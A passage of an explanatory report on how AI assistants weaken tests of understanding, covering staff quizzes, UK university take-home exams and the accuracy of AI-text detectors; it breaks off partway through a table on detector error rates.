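# AI assistants and tests of staff understanding

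## What a test of understanding measures, and how an AI assistant can break it

Organisations test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. A university examines its students, a medical board certifies doctors, and a software team asks a programmer to explain a change before it goes live. This report calls all such tests "comprehension checks", whether they are quizzes, interviews, oral exams or reviews of finished work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to use an AI assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. These assistants can now answer many of the questions in comprehension checks, so a pass may show only that the assistant could answer them.

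Suppose an insurance company uses software to score each claim for likely fraud, and a claims manager must pass a ten-question online quiz about the software before she may sign off on the scores. She pastes the questions into an AI assistant, copies the answers back and gets nine out of ten.

The score of nine out of ten is good evidence about the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the manager understands the software. She may not know the answers, or she may know them and have let the assistant type them to save ten minutes, as plenty of people would. The company's record will show a pass in both cases.

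### Understanding, validity and security

For someone responsible for a system, understanding it consists of four abilities. She can explain why the software gave a claim a high score. She can predict what will happen to the score if the claimant's address is missing. She can find faults, such as the one claim in a batch that the software scored using the wrong date. And she can intervene, which means knowing when to override a score, when to switch the scoring off and whom to call.

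Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how much people must still understand of work they hand to AI, divide understanding slightly differently, into three capacities: checking an output beyond whether it sounds right, rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognising a case that the system cannot handle. Prediction is worth adding to their list because a tester can score it against what the software then does. On their account, strength in one capacity cannot make up for the loss of another, so a quiz that reports a single average could give 80% to a manager who does not know when to stop the system.

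They do not ask for full manual skill. How much understanding is enough depends on the role. A programmer, for example, need not remember syntax but must be able to reason about how a program can fail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets a similar limit. It proposes that independent auditors question the people behind a piece of AI research about what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Nobody would have to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour, because the field mostly cannot.

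Validity is how well a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it, here that the person understands. Phillip Dawson, who co-directs an assessment research centre at Deakin University in Australia, describes it more plainly as "assessing what we mean to assess" (quoted by Times Higher Education in *AI*). Assessment security is how well a test ensures that the answers come from the person taking it. Dawson defines it as "measures taken to harden assessment against attempts to cheat" (reproduced in a University of Queensland presentation). A false pass is a pass by someone who lacks the understanding that the test is meant to show.

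Security bears on whether the person being tested gave the answers. Validity also depends on whether the test asked the right questions, and a test can meet either condition without the other. If the company puts the manager in a locked room and asks her which year it bought the software, the answer is hers, but it doesn't show whether she understands the software, and closer surveillance wouldn't change that. If the company instead asks her to work out why the software scored forty near-identical claims differently, and lets her do it at home over a weekend, the question is excellent, but the company has no idea who answered it. Improving the question further wouldn't solve that problem.

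Universities have spent much of their effort trying to determine who wrote the work they assess. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, a review of research and policy on AI in university assessment, Ansari (2026) argues that nobody can now say with confidence whether a human produced a piece of work. Ansari recommends that institutions ask instead what each assessment is supposed to establish and whether it still does so when AI is available. That is a better place to start, but authorship still matters because the company needs the manager's own answer to the test question. Ansari accepts this and recommends building on supervised conditions and live questioning.

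### How help gets in

This matters mainly because the quiz has consequences. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, makes a similar argument that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it tracks. This applies to a quiz that decides who keeps the right to sign off claims, and an AI assistant makes the results easier to corrupt. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, takes Campbell's argument as a reason to guard measures against distortion rather than give up measuring, which seems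 right for staff quizzes too.

Help can enter at four points: during the test, before it, in the study material, and in the writing or marking.

The most obvious way to break a test with an assistant is to use it during the test, in a second window or on a phone beside the keyboard. A rule against this works only as well as it is enforced, and Ansari notes that a ban people are likely to break does harm of its own, because whoever reads the results will assume that everybody kept it. Test designers often respond by asking about things an assistant is unlikely to know, such as a recent meeting or a local case. Ansari calls this friction and expects it to wear off as models improve. Supervised conditions and unpredictable oral questions count as assurance, because they depend far less on the weaknesses of current models.

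Help before the test is harder to detect than help during it, because the person sits the test alone. Medical certification boards rely on large confidential banks of questions. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) describes how publicly available models, working only from published exam materials, can produce questions that resemble the confidential ones in meaning and style. A candidate who memorises enough of these questions and their answers could pass a perfectly secure test without understanding the material.

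If an assistant wrote the summary that the company gives staff to learn about its fraud software, every reader gets the same mistakes and omissions. Even a faultless summary has limits. Lin and colleagues argue that reading an explanation is different from being able to rebuild the reasoning, and a multiple-choice quiz may reward people who merely recognise the right sentence.

The organisation can also let an assistant write or mark the test. If the assistant that wrote the summary also writes the quiz and the answer key, the quiz measures agreement with the summary, and a manager who has spotted a real error in the summary loses a mark for answering correctly. Bodkin and colleagues let their auditors use AI to prepare, but require them to grade from their own understanding.

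AI can also help the people who set a test. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (Islam and Roelleke, 2026) describes a database module at a UK university whose teachers tried draft exam questions on tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek before using them. When a generic prompt produced a nearly complete answer, they rewrote the question. For example, they changed "List and explain the data warehouse schemas" to ask students to list and classify the main ones. This is a good habit, though such a small change looks like friction in Ansari's sense, and a better model would probably answer the new question well too.

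### Preparation and substitution

It is legitimate to study with an assistant. The manager might ask it to explain a term she has forgotten, set her practice cases or criticise her reasoning, and then take the quiz knowing more than she did before. Whether this is preparation or substitution depends on what she can still do without the assistant. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of long-term AI use, includes this distinction in its variables. It counts AI use as zero substitution when the AI serves only as a tutor, a checker or a source of feedback, and the person still has to reason from first principles. It counts work as debt when a person produced it with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct it alone. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students a similar rule, that help is legitimate so far as it strengthens their own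 analysis.

In a randomised trial that Ansari reports, an AI tutor lowered students' unaided exam scores in one form but not in another. The trial involved nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Those with unguided access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did 48% better in practice than the control group, but about 17% worse on an unaided exam in the same session. Students who used a guarded version of the tutor did even better in practice, without doing worse on the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both groups would have seemed to be learning.

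Cramming complicates what a pass shows. The manager could sign off scores on Monday with no idea how the software works, study hard on Tuesday and pass honestly on Wednesday. Her pass would be sound evidence that she understands the software now, but misleading as evidence that anyone understood it when Monday's claims went out. Bodkin and colleagues care about understanding at the time of approval, so their auditors would give people short notice, probe for rehearsed answers and weigh evidence of what people understood then.

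### One hundred staff

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the harm from substitution grows. Suppose the insurer has 100 claims staff, of whom 60 understand the software and 40 do not. The company runs the quiz because nobody there knows who is who. Staff who understand the software pass 95% of the time, since a few misread a question or have a bad day, and staff who don't understand it pass 10% of the time, by luck.

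Without assistants, 57 of the 60 employees who understand pass, and so do 4 of the 40 who don't. So 57 of the 61 passes, or 93%, come from employees who understand. Before the quiz, the company's best estimate was a 60% chance that any one employee understood. A pass raises that to 93%, so the quiz is useful.

Suppose half of the 40 people who don't understand use an assistant that passes 95% of the time. Those 20 people get 19 passes, and the 20 who are still guessing get 2. Of the 78 passes in total, 57, or 73%, come from people who understand. If all 40 use the assistant, they get 38 passes, and 57 of the 95 total passes, or 60%, come from people who understand. That is the same as the share of all staff who understand, so passing the quiz is no longer evidence of understanding.

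| Of the 40 who do not understand | Sound passes | False passes | All passes | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None use an assistant | 57 | 4 | 61 | 93% |
| 20 use one | 57 | 21 | 78 | 73% |
| All 40 use one | 57 | 38 | 95 | 60% |

How strongly a pass indicates understanding depends on the ratio of the pass rate among employees who understand to the rate among those who don't. The odds that a random employee understands start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and a pass multiplies those odds by the ratio. With no assistants, the ratio is 95 to 10, or 9.5, and a pass raises the odds to about 14 to 1. If half of those who don't understand use an assistant, their group passes 52.5% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.8, and a pass raises the odds only to 2.7 to 1. If all of them use one, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. These results hold whether or not the employees who understand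 also use the assistant, as long as they still pass 95% of the time. If the assistant never failed and only those who don't understand used it, a pass would slightly lower the chance that an employee understands, from 60% to 59%, because 57 of every 97 passes would come from employees who understand.

The company sees only the column of all passes, which rises from 61 to 78 to 95 as the quiz gets worse at measuring understanding. Fails also stop indicating a lack of understanding. Without assistants, 39 people fail, and 36 of them lack understanding. When all 40 cheat, 5 people fail, and 3 of them know the software well.

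Better questions alone do not fix this. If the company rewrites the quiz so that nobody can pass by guessing, but the assistant does as well as before, the 2 lucky passes in the middle row disappear. Then 57 of 76 passes are sound, which raises the share only from 73% to 75%.

### When the assistant belongs in the test

A test that bans AI assistants measures the wrong thing when an organisation wants to know what a person can do with one. If the insurer cares only that letters to claimants are clear and correct, and every letter will go through an assistant anyway, the sensible test is one where the manager uses the assistant and is marked on the letters. Ansari's classification distinguishes tasks without AI, which show what someone can do unaided, from tasks that permit AI, which show the quality of the work they produce with the tools available. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering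 Education* (2026) recommends a mixture for programming courses, in which some tasks restrict AI, some permit it but require evidence of the process, and some require it so that students learn to criticise its output.

Islam and Roelleke went furthest in that direction. In their database exam, students had to supply an answer from the web or an AI tool with its source, write their own answer, and then assess the one they had found. Students earned marks for judging the tool's work. Islam and Roelleke present this as a reusable design and do not claim a measured gain in learning. An obvious weakness is that the exam ran online, and an assistant can write the critique too. Ansari raises the same problem with unsupervised critique tasks in general and would pair them with a short oral or supervised check.

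Aided tests mislead most when the person's job includes catching the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 19 of every 20 questions about the fraud software right. On a 20-question quiz, a manager who copies every answer scores 19, and a manager who knows the software well enough to correct the error scores 20. Their scores differ by one mark, although the second manager catches every error and the first catches none, and catching errors is the reason for having a person there. Managers in this job need skill with the tool, but they also need unaided understanding, and only an unaided test will show whether they have it.

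Lin and colleagues are concerned with recoverability, meaning whether a person can still reason when help is absent, delayed or in dispute. They would not forbid tools at work. They argue that a more reliable assistant does not remove the problem, because people get little practice in dealing with failures that are rare. Their position paper defines a minimum level of understanding but does not measure it for any job, so the insurer cannot take a pass mark from it.

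Working with an AI assistant may not be enough to give people an understanding of the work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants studied computer code with or without AI assistance, then took a four-question quiz without the AI. Participants got all four questions right in 50.0% of cases after assistance and 58.3% without it, and the planned statistical analysis found no significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters read this as an absence of evidence for a benefit, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. Reaction times, their objective measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with assistance, but participants' own reports did not reflect the extra load. A manager's feeling that she followed everything the assistant showed her is therefore a poor substitute for a test. It is an even poorer one when she oversees the assistant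 itself, because a fault in the assistant can then distort both the work and her answers about it.

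## Coursework and take-home exams at English universities

Students at English universities do much of the work that counts towards their degrees with nobody watching. They may write an essay over several weeks, or open an exam paper at home in the morning and upload their answers that afternoon. Universities moved their exams online in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, and many have not moved them all back. About three in four UK universities count remote online exams towards final grades, according to The Spectator Australia's description of a report that Philip Newton wrote for the think tank Policy Exchange. Only 10% use online invigilation for all of these exams. According to *The Perfect Storm*, a report on AI and assessment in UK higher education, employers, regulators and the public base their confidence in a degree on assessment.

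### An experiment with 33 invented students

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if students at the University of Reading submitted only AI output. In the summer of 2023, they used GPT-4 to answer at-home exams in five modules of the psychology degree, with accounts that the university's IT staff set up for 33 fictitious students. Three exams required four short answers of up to 200 words each within two and a half hours, and two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

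The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt that set a word count and asked for references to academic literature. They removed any reference list that GPT-4 added, because the exams didn't require one, and otherwise left the wording alone. When two invented students had to answer the same question, the researchers used the regenerate button to get a new answer.

The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students. They marked anonymous scripts as usual, unaware of the experiment, but they knew about ChatGPT, which was in the news every day. The department had also told them in its guidance to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, material the module hadn't taught and references that didn't support the claims. The exam software had no AI detector.

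| Exam | Format | Real scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| All five | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. The essay software compared each script with a large database of existing texts, but nobody flagged any of the AI essays.

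The AI scripts also scored higher than the real ones, by an average of just over half a degree class, or a little over five marks out of 100.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform real ones. This figure compares groups of scripts, not one AI script with one student's. For each module, they randomly drew as many real scripts as there were AI scripts, checked whether the AI group had the higher median grade, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI group had the higher median in nearly every draw in four modules and in 19% of draws in the final-year module, and 83.4% is roughly the average of the five results. For comparing individual scripts, a better guide is that 16% of real scripts scored higher than the median AI script in the same module.

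The 33 candidates were fictitious and AI wrote their answers, so every pass they earned was a false pass. The experiment therefore shows that a student could do well in most of these exams without understanding the subject, but not how many students did. Scarfe and colleagues say they have no way to estimate that number, although they expect that AI use was widespread. If it was, some of the 1,134 scripts from real students were also AI work, and the experiment was partly comparing AI with AI.

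The study also does not report how often markers flagged real scripts, so the flags are hard to judge. If markers flagged 1% of real scripts, or about 11, flags would be rare but fairly informative, because an AI script would be six times as likely to be flagged. If they flagged 6%, a flag would be no evidence that a script was AI-written.

The results come from one department in one summer. Markers have since had three more years to get used to AI prose, but models have also improved greatly. Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate overestimates how often markers would catch real cheating, because a real student would probably edit the text. GPT-4's weak results in the final-year module are little reassurance, since they come from three scripts by a 2023 model.

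### First-class marks with very little spread

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, did something similar with the whole first year of a mathematics degree. In March 2025 they gave the model that then ran the ChatGPT website all 33 questions from the eight written exams that a research-intensive UK university set in 2024–25. They told it to answer like a mathematics undergraduate and gave it no lecture notes. They kept five answers to each question, copied them by hand into 40 exam scripts and had markers grade them along with the students' scripts. They took care to disguise the AI scripts, so the study does not show whether markers could have spotted them.

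The model's average mark was 71.1 out of 100, a low first-class result. The 128 students who sat all eight exams, without notes, averaged 69.1, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The model's module averages ranged from 53.8 in Integration to 86.2 in Multivariable Calculus. It lost marks in Integration because it relied on results that students normally meet in their third year. A student who had pasted in the lecture notes might have avoided that mistake. Walker and colleagues call their figures a crude lower bound.

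The model averaged 67% on parts of questions that required applying a method in a new situation, and its most common result was full marks.

The spread of the marks differed far more than the averages. The standard deviation, which measures how far marks typically lie from the average, was 15.1 for the students' averages over the eight exams and 1.5 for the AI's. Walker and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the independence of the AI's answers. A lucky answer to one question has no bearing on the next, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 33 questions. A student who is strong in algebra tends to be strong in calculus, so students' marks rise and fall together. If the students' marks in the eight modules had been independent, the standard deviation of their averages would have been about 6. Even within single modules, the AI's standard deviation ran from 3.1 to 6.5, against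 14.2 to 24.8 for the students.

Low spread matters because an exam can rank students only if the differences between their marks come from differences between the students. In the real exams, if the marks followed a bell curve, a student ahead of 90% of the class scored about 39 marks more than a student ahead of 10%. If all 128 students had taken the exams at home and pasted every question into the model, the gap would have been about 4 marks, and it would have depended on which answers the model happened to produce that day. If the class sat the exams again in the same way, the order would be reshuffled at random, so an employer could not use the marks to identify the best mathematician in the year.

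In a real class, some students would paste in everything, some would paste in a little and check it, and some would do their own work, but the ranking would still be less accurate. A student who would score 45 on her own, roughly in the bottom 6% of the class, would get about 71 if she alone pasted in the questions, and would overtake more than half of her classmates. A student who would have scored 90 has no reason to do the same, because he would lose 19 marks.

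Even if every student pasted in AI answers to every question, the class average would rise by only two marks, so the department might not notice. The spread of marks would shrink sharply, but the department would see this only if it checked.

An exam that certifies competence without ranking people can legitimately have a narrow spread of marks if everybody has learned the material. But it still has to fail those who haven't, and the model's marks are too high for that. Its lowest module average, 53.8, would be a comfortable pass on Reading's scale, where the lowest passing grade is 42.

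### What students say they do

Neither experiment measures how many students get this kind of help. The usual source for that is a yearly survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the third edition, for which a polling company questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates across the UK in December 2025, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The share of students who said they had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2026.

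The survey asked students which things on a list they had "ever done" with generative AI when preparing assessed work. The list runs from ordinary study help to handing in AI text, so these figures are not cheating rates. The 94% would include a third-year student who once asked ChatGPT to explain a term in her first year.

| Use of AI in preparing assessed work (2026) | Have ever done it | Typically consider it acceptable |
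|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it themselves | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Putting AI text directly into the work | 12% | 15% |
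| None of these | 6% | 4% |

Students most commonly use AI for help they might once have sought from a friend or a librarian. The use closest to the Reading experiment is putting AI text directly into the work, which rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Some courses now allow or require AI text, so these figures don't measure misconduct. The three rows about AI text can't be added together, because students could tick more than one.

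The survey may also miss some cheating, because people tend to under-report things that could get them into trouble. HEPI's *Policy Note 61* (2025), on the previous year's survey, said there was "little evidence here that AI tools are being misused to cheat", but such evidence would be hard to find in a survey that relies on students' own accounts.

As with the insurer's quiz, the damage depends on who uses the help. If the 12% are mostly students who would otherwise fail, many of the students the exam is meant to identify will pass, but if they are strong students saving time, the same students will pass as before. The survey doesn't link AI use to ability, so it doesn't show which is the case.

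### What staff and students told the regulator

The Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, worked with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, to study universities' responses to AI between June and September 2026. The regulator's report, *Making AI work for students*, published on 11 November 2026, draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *94 procent van de studenten gebruikt AI*, reports that they were 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions.

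Students described coursemates who finished an assignment with AI in a few minutes and got grades similar to those of students who had done the work themselves. Some of these coursemates could not recall basic details of what they had just handed in. One student said people had openly admitted to writing a whole essay with ChatGPT and had done it again because nobody caught them the first time. Another found it discouraging to write an essay alone and get exactly the same grade as somebody who hadn't. Lecturers described large numbers of scripts with the same style and references, and one feared that AI would make it almost impossible to assess students in some areas.

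The account of students who can't recall their own essays is the most relevant to understanding, because it describes people who passed a comprehension check and then failed an informal one in conversation. But it is testimony, much of it second-hand, and it cannot show how common such cases are. Participants answered an open call, which probably attracted people with complaints, and there were fewer students than institutions. The claim about similar grades is more credible than the rest, because the Reading experiment found the same thing by measurement.

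The lecturers' stories also help to explain why human markers are so poor at catching AI work. A marker who reads forty essays with the same structure and the same three references can reasonably suspect that an assistant wrote many of them, but cannot tell which ones from the resemblance alone, since some students may have taken the references from the reading list. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the regulator's report says that people do not reliably recognise AI text and that detection software is erratic and easy to get around. The Office for Students adds that it is usually impossible to prove whether a student has followed a university's AI policy. In HEPI's survey, fear of being accused of cheating by their university was among students' most common reasons for using AI less.

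### The regulator's advice and its threat

The Office for Students concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge that the assessments are meant to test. It says that secure approaches, designed to prevent AI use, "will often be the most effective", and mentions closed-book exams, presentations and other assessments in controlled environments. *Office for Students Warns AI Threatens University Assessments*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, also lists practical and performance-based assessments. The regulator also sees value in assignments that build AI in, if universities design them carefully enough to remain valid.

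Head Topics reports a lecturer's complaint that AI now affects presentation slides as well. A student can also memorise a script that an AI assistant wrote, so the security of a presentation probably depends on the questions afterwards.

The Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* requires every registered university to ensure that "each assessment is valid and reliable". The regulator last updated that rule on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. UA.News' *England’s regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI* relays a report in The Guardian that universities without reliable ways of checking students' knowledge could breach their registration conditions and face sanctions. Welingelichte Kringen lists fines and the withdrawal of funding among the possible penalties.

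On a plain reading, the rule is about assessments, so a university could break it if its assessments can no longer show what students know, even if nobody proves that a student cheated. It is less clear how the regulator would decide such a case. The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) says that research participants wanted more clarity on how the registration conditions apply to AI, and the government has told the regulator to clarify them quickly.

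### Replies from universities

Universities UK, which represents 147 institutions, replied that many had already adapted by adding in-person exams, assessing the process behind a piece of work and allowing AI under controlled conditions. It also argued that reviewing assessments once would not be enough, because the technology keeps changing. This argument is weaker for closed-book exams held in a hall without phones.

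Kelly Coate, provost of the private Richmond American University London, objected more strongly, arguing in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that in-person exams would be a poor test of students' skills. She has a point if the skill is working with an assistant. Scarfe and colleagues also expect realistic assessments to include AI eventually, although they call a return to supervised exams a simple and easy way to deal with AI misconduct. But the regulator complains that take-home work no longer shows what a student can do alone, which a supervised exam still can.

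In-person exams have weaknesses too. Josh Freeman, who wrote HEPI's 2025 report, warned that closed-book exams with predictable questions "are not immune" because students can prepare answers with AI in advance, according to Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments*. Exam halls and oral exams also take time and money, according to the regulator's own report. The Policy Exchange report still recommends returning to in-person assessment and ending unsupervised remote exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*.

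A department could test whether its take-home exams still work by giving one class two papers of equal difficulty on the same material, one at home and one in a hall, with half the class sitting the hall paper first. Comparing how students ranked on each paper would be more informative than comparing the averages, because the hall average could be lower just because students there also lose their notes and the internet. If the students who did best at home also did best in the hall, the home paper would still be measuring something about them. If the students with the top home marks were scattered across the hall rankings, the department would have reason to stop using the home paper to rank its students.

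## AI-text detectors and remote proctoring

A university that still sets take-home papers can police them with AI-text detectors or remote proctoring. A detector is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, and the university runs it on the finished papers. Remote proctoring watches students while they write, by camera, screen recording or locked-down software. Both are forms of assessment security, so neither can show whether students understand what they hand in.

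### How detectors work

An AI model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and mostly picks tokens that are likely to follow the ones before. The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and record the probability that the model gave each token. They summarize these probabilities as perplexity, which is 10 if the model gave every token a one-in-ten chance and 50 if it gave every token a one-in-fifty chance. They treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some detectors also use burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text, because people tend to mix predictable sentences with unusual ones.

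Plenty of human writing is predictable too, including most lab reports and most essays by people who learned English as teenagers and stick to phrases they are sure of.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, separate these simple statistics from newer "zero-shot" detectors, which also start from a language model's probabilities but use them less directly. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Both models will give high probabilities to an essay on a stock topic, so the comparison partly cancels out the topic's effect.

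Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers label a large number of human and AI texts and adjust a neural network until it sorts them correctly. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while a third, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and burstiness. A classifier can use any feature that distinguished the human texts from the AI texts in its training data, including style, and it is hard to tell which features led to a particular verdict.

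Watermarks work only if the company that runs the model adds them. In one common design, the company's software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model more likely to choose from one half. In 200 words, a person who doesn't know the key will choose about 100 from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 such words is nearly six standard deviations above that average, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in style. But thorough rewriting weakens the watermark, and a student can pick a model that has none.

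Detectors can flag human text as AI (a false positive) or fail to flag AI text (a miss). Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also produces more false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first decide how many false positives they can tolerate, then compare detectors on that basis.

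A detector's score is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". That could mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, a 98% chance that the student used AI at some point, or that 98% of the text resembles AI writing.

### Error rates in recent tests

AI-text detectors gained a poor reputation in 2023. OpenAI released one that January that caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it in July, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence vs. Universities* (2026). The best commercial detectors are now much more accurate.

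Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages were written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The AI passages came from three leading models of the time. When the prompt was a few plain words, the three detectors missed 0, 2 and 1 of 297 passages. When Epoch AI showed the model five passages by a real author and asked for something in the same style, they missed 30, 32 and 53. Scientific prose was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages in which Google's Gemini model imitated an author.

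A detector with a true error rate of 0.6% would still make no errors in 495 passages about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't show that the rate is zero. At 0.6%, the detector would wrongly flag 60 students in 10,000 honest scripts. The test also used professional writers, whose prose isn't much like a second-year essay.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays. Because ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, they could treat every flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 as a mistake. GPTZero, at its strictest setting, wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of those essays, and Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% or less. Since each applicant sent several essays, 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged by GPTZero.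 Pangram wrongly flagged 6% to 12% of applicants when its "mixed" verdicts, for texts it judged part human and part AI, were also counted.

Nobody knows which later applicants used AI, so the study could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed. But the two detectors disagreed for 2025, when GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants and Pangram did so for 46%.

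Free detectors are much worse. Park and colleagues ran 13 that anyone can download on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT's release. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.0% and 100% of the manuscripts, and six flagged more than 85%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found similar problems when it tested public detectors trained on English on Kazakh text. One flagged 81% of human passages and rated human text as more AI-like than machine text.

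The three commercial tools in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, suggests a minimum of 300 words. The short answers in the Reading experiment were limited to 200 words, so they would have fallen below that minimum.

### Text that a student has edited

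Students seldom hand in exactly what a model produced. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on edited text, using the abstracts of 642 published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half the papers dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. For each paper, a Gemini model polished the existing abstract, polished it again with access to the full paper, and wrote a new abstract from the paper alone. Karr and colleagues scored all the abstracts with Pangram and GPTZero, ran them through a commercial "humanizer", software that rewrites text to get past detectors, and scored them again.

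Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram missed about 3% of the abstracts the model wrote from scratch, and GPTZero missed about 15%. Of the abstracts the model had only polished, Pangram flagged 64% in the older group and 80% in the recent one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After the humanizer rewrote the AI versions, both detectors missed at least 96% of them.

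Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. That depends on what a university counts as honest editing. Their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many lecturers would object to it. The humanizer result is harder to dismiss, although they didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense. It also seems to conflict with Jabarian and Imas's study, described in Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, in which Pangram still performed well on humanized text. The two teams tested different texts at different times, and both detectors and humanizers change every few months, so a university can't rely on either result for long.

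Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as AI-written, and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues link this gap partly to long and academic words. But Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from a decade earlier, so many of the recent flags may be correct.

### Writers using a second language

A 2023 study made many universities wary of detectors. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. *Who Wrote This?*, which retells the study, warns that the figures may not apply to current detectors.

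Findings that detectors are biased against non-native English writers probably don't apply to the best detectors. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher false-positive rate among international applicants and among those who had taken English tests, and found none. These were applicants to a selective master's programme, so their English was probably better than that of many first-year students. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant difference for non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum, but Turnitin was reporting on its own product. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic writers' style for AI.

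Free detectors still wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated, and editing can raise or lower the error rate. Park and colleagues tested detectors on manuscripts before and after a native speaker edited them. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25.2% of the manuscripts before editing and 31.6% after, while MAGE's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Each manuscript's author and argument stayed the same, so the detectors were responding to style. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native writers fare worse. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

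### One thousand scripts

Suppose a university receives 1,000 scripts, 300 of them written by AI. Its detector catches 80% of the AI scripts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that Turnitin claims a false-positive rate of at most 1% for whole documents. The detector correctly flags 240 AI scripts and wrongly flags 7 of the 700 human scripts. If students then learn to edit AI text and the catch rate falls to 30%, the detector correctly flags 90 scripts, misses 210 and still wrongly flags 7.

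| AI scripts in 1,000 | Catch rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
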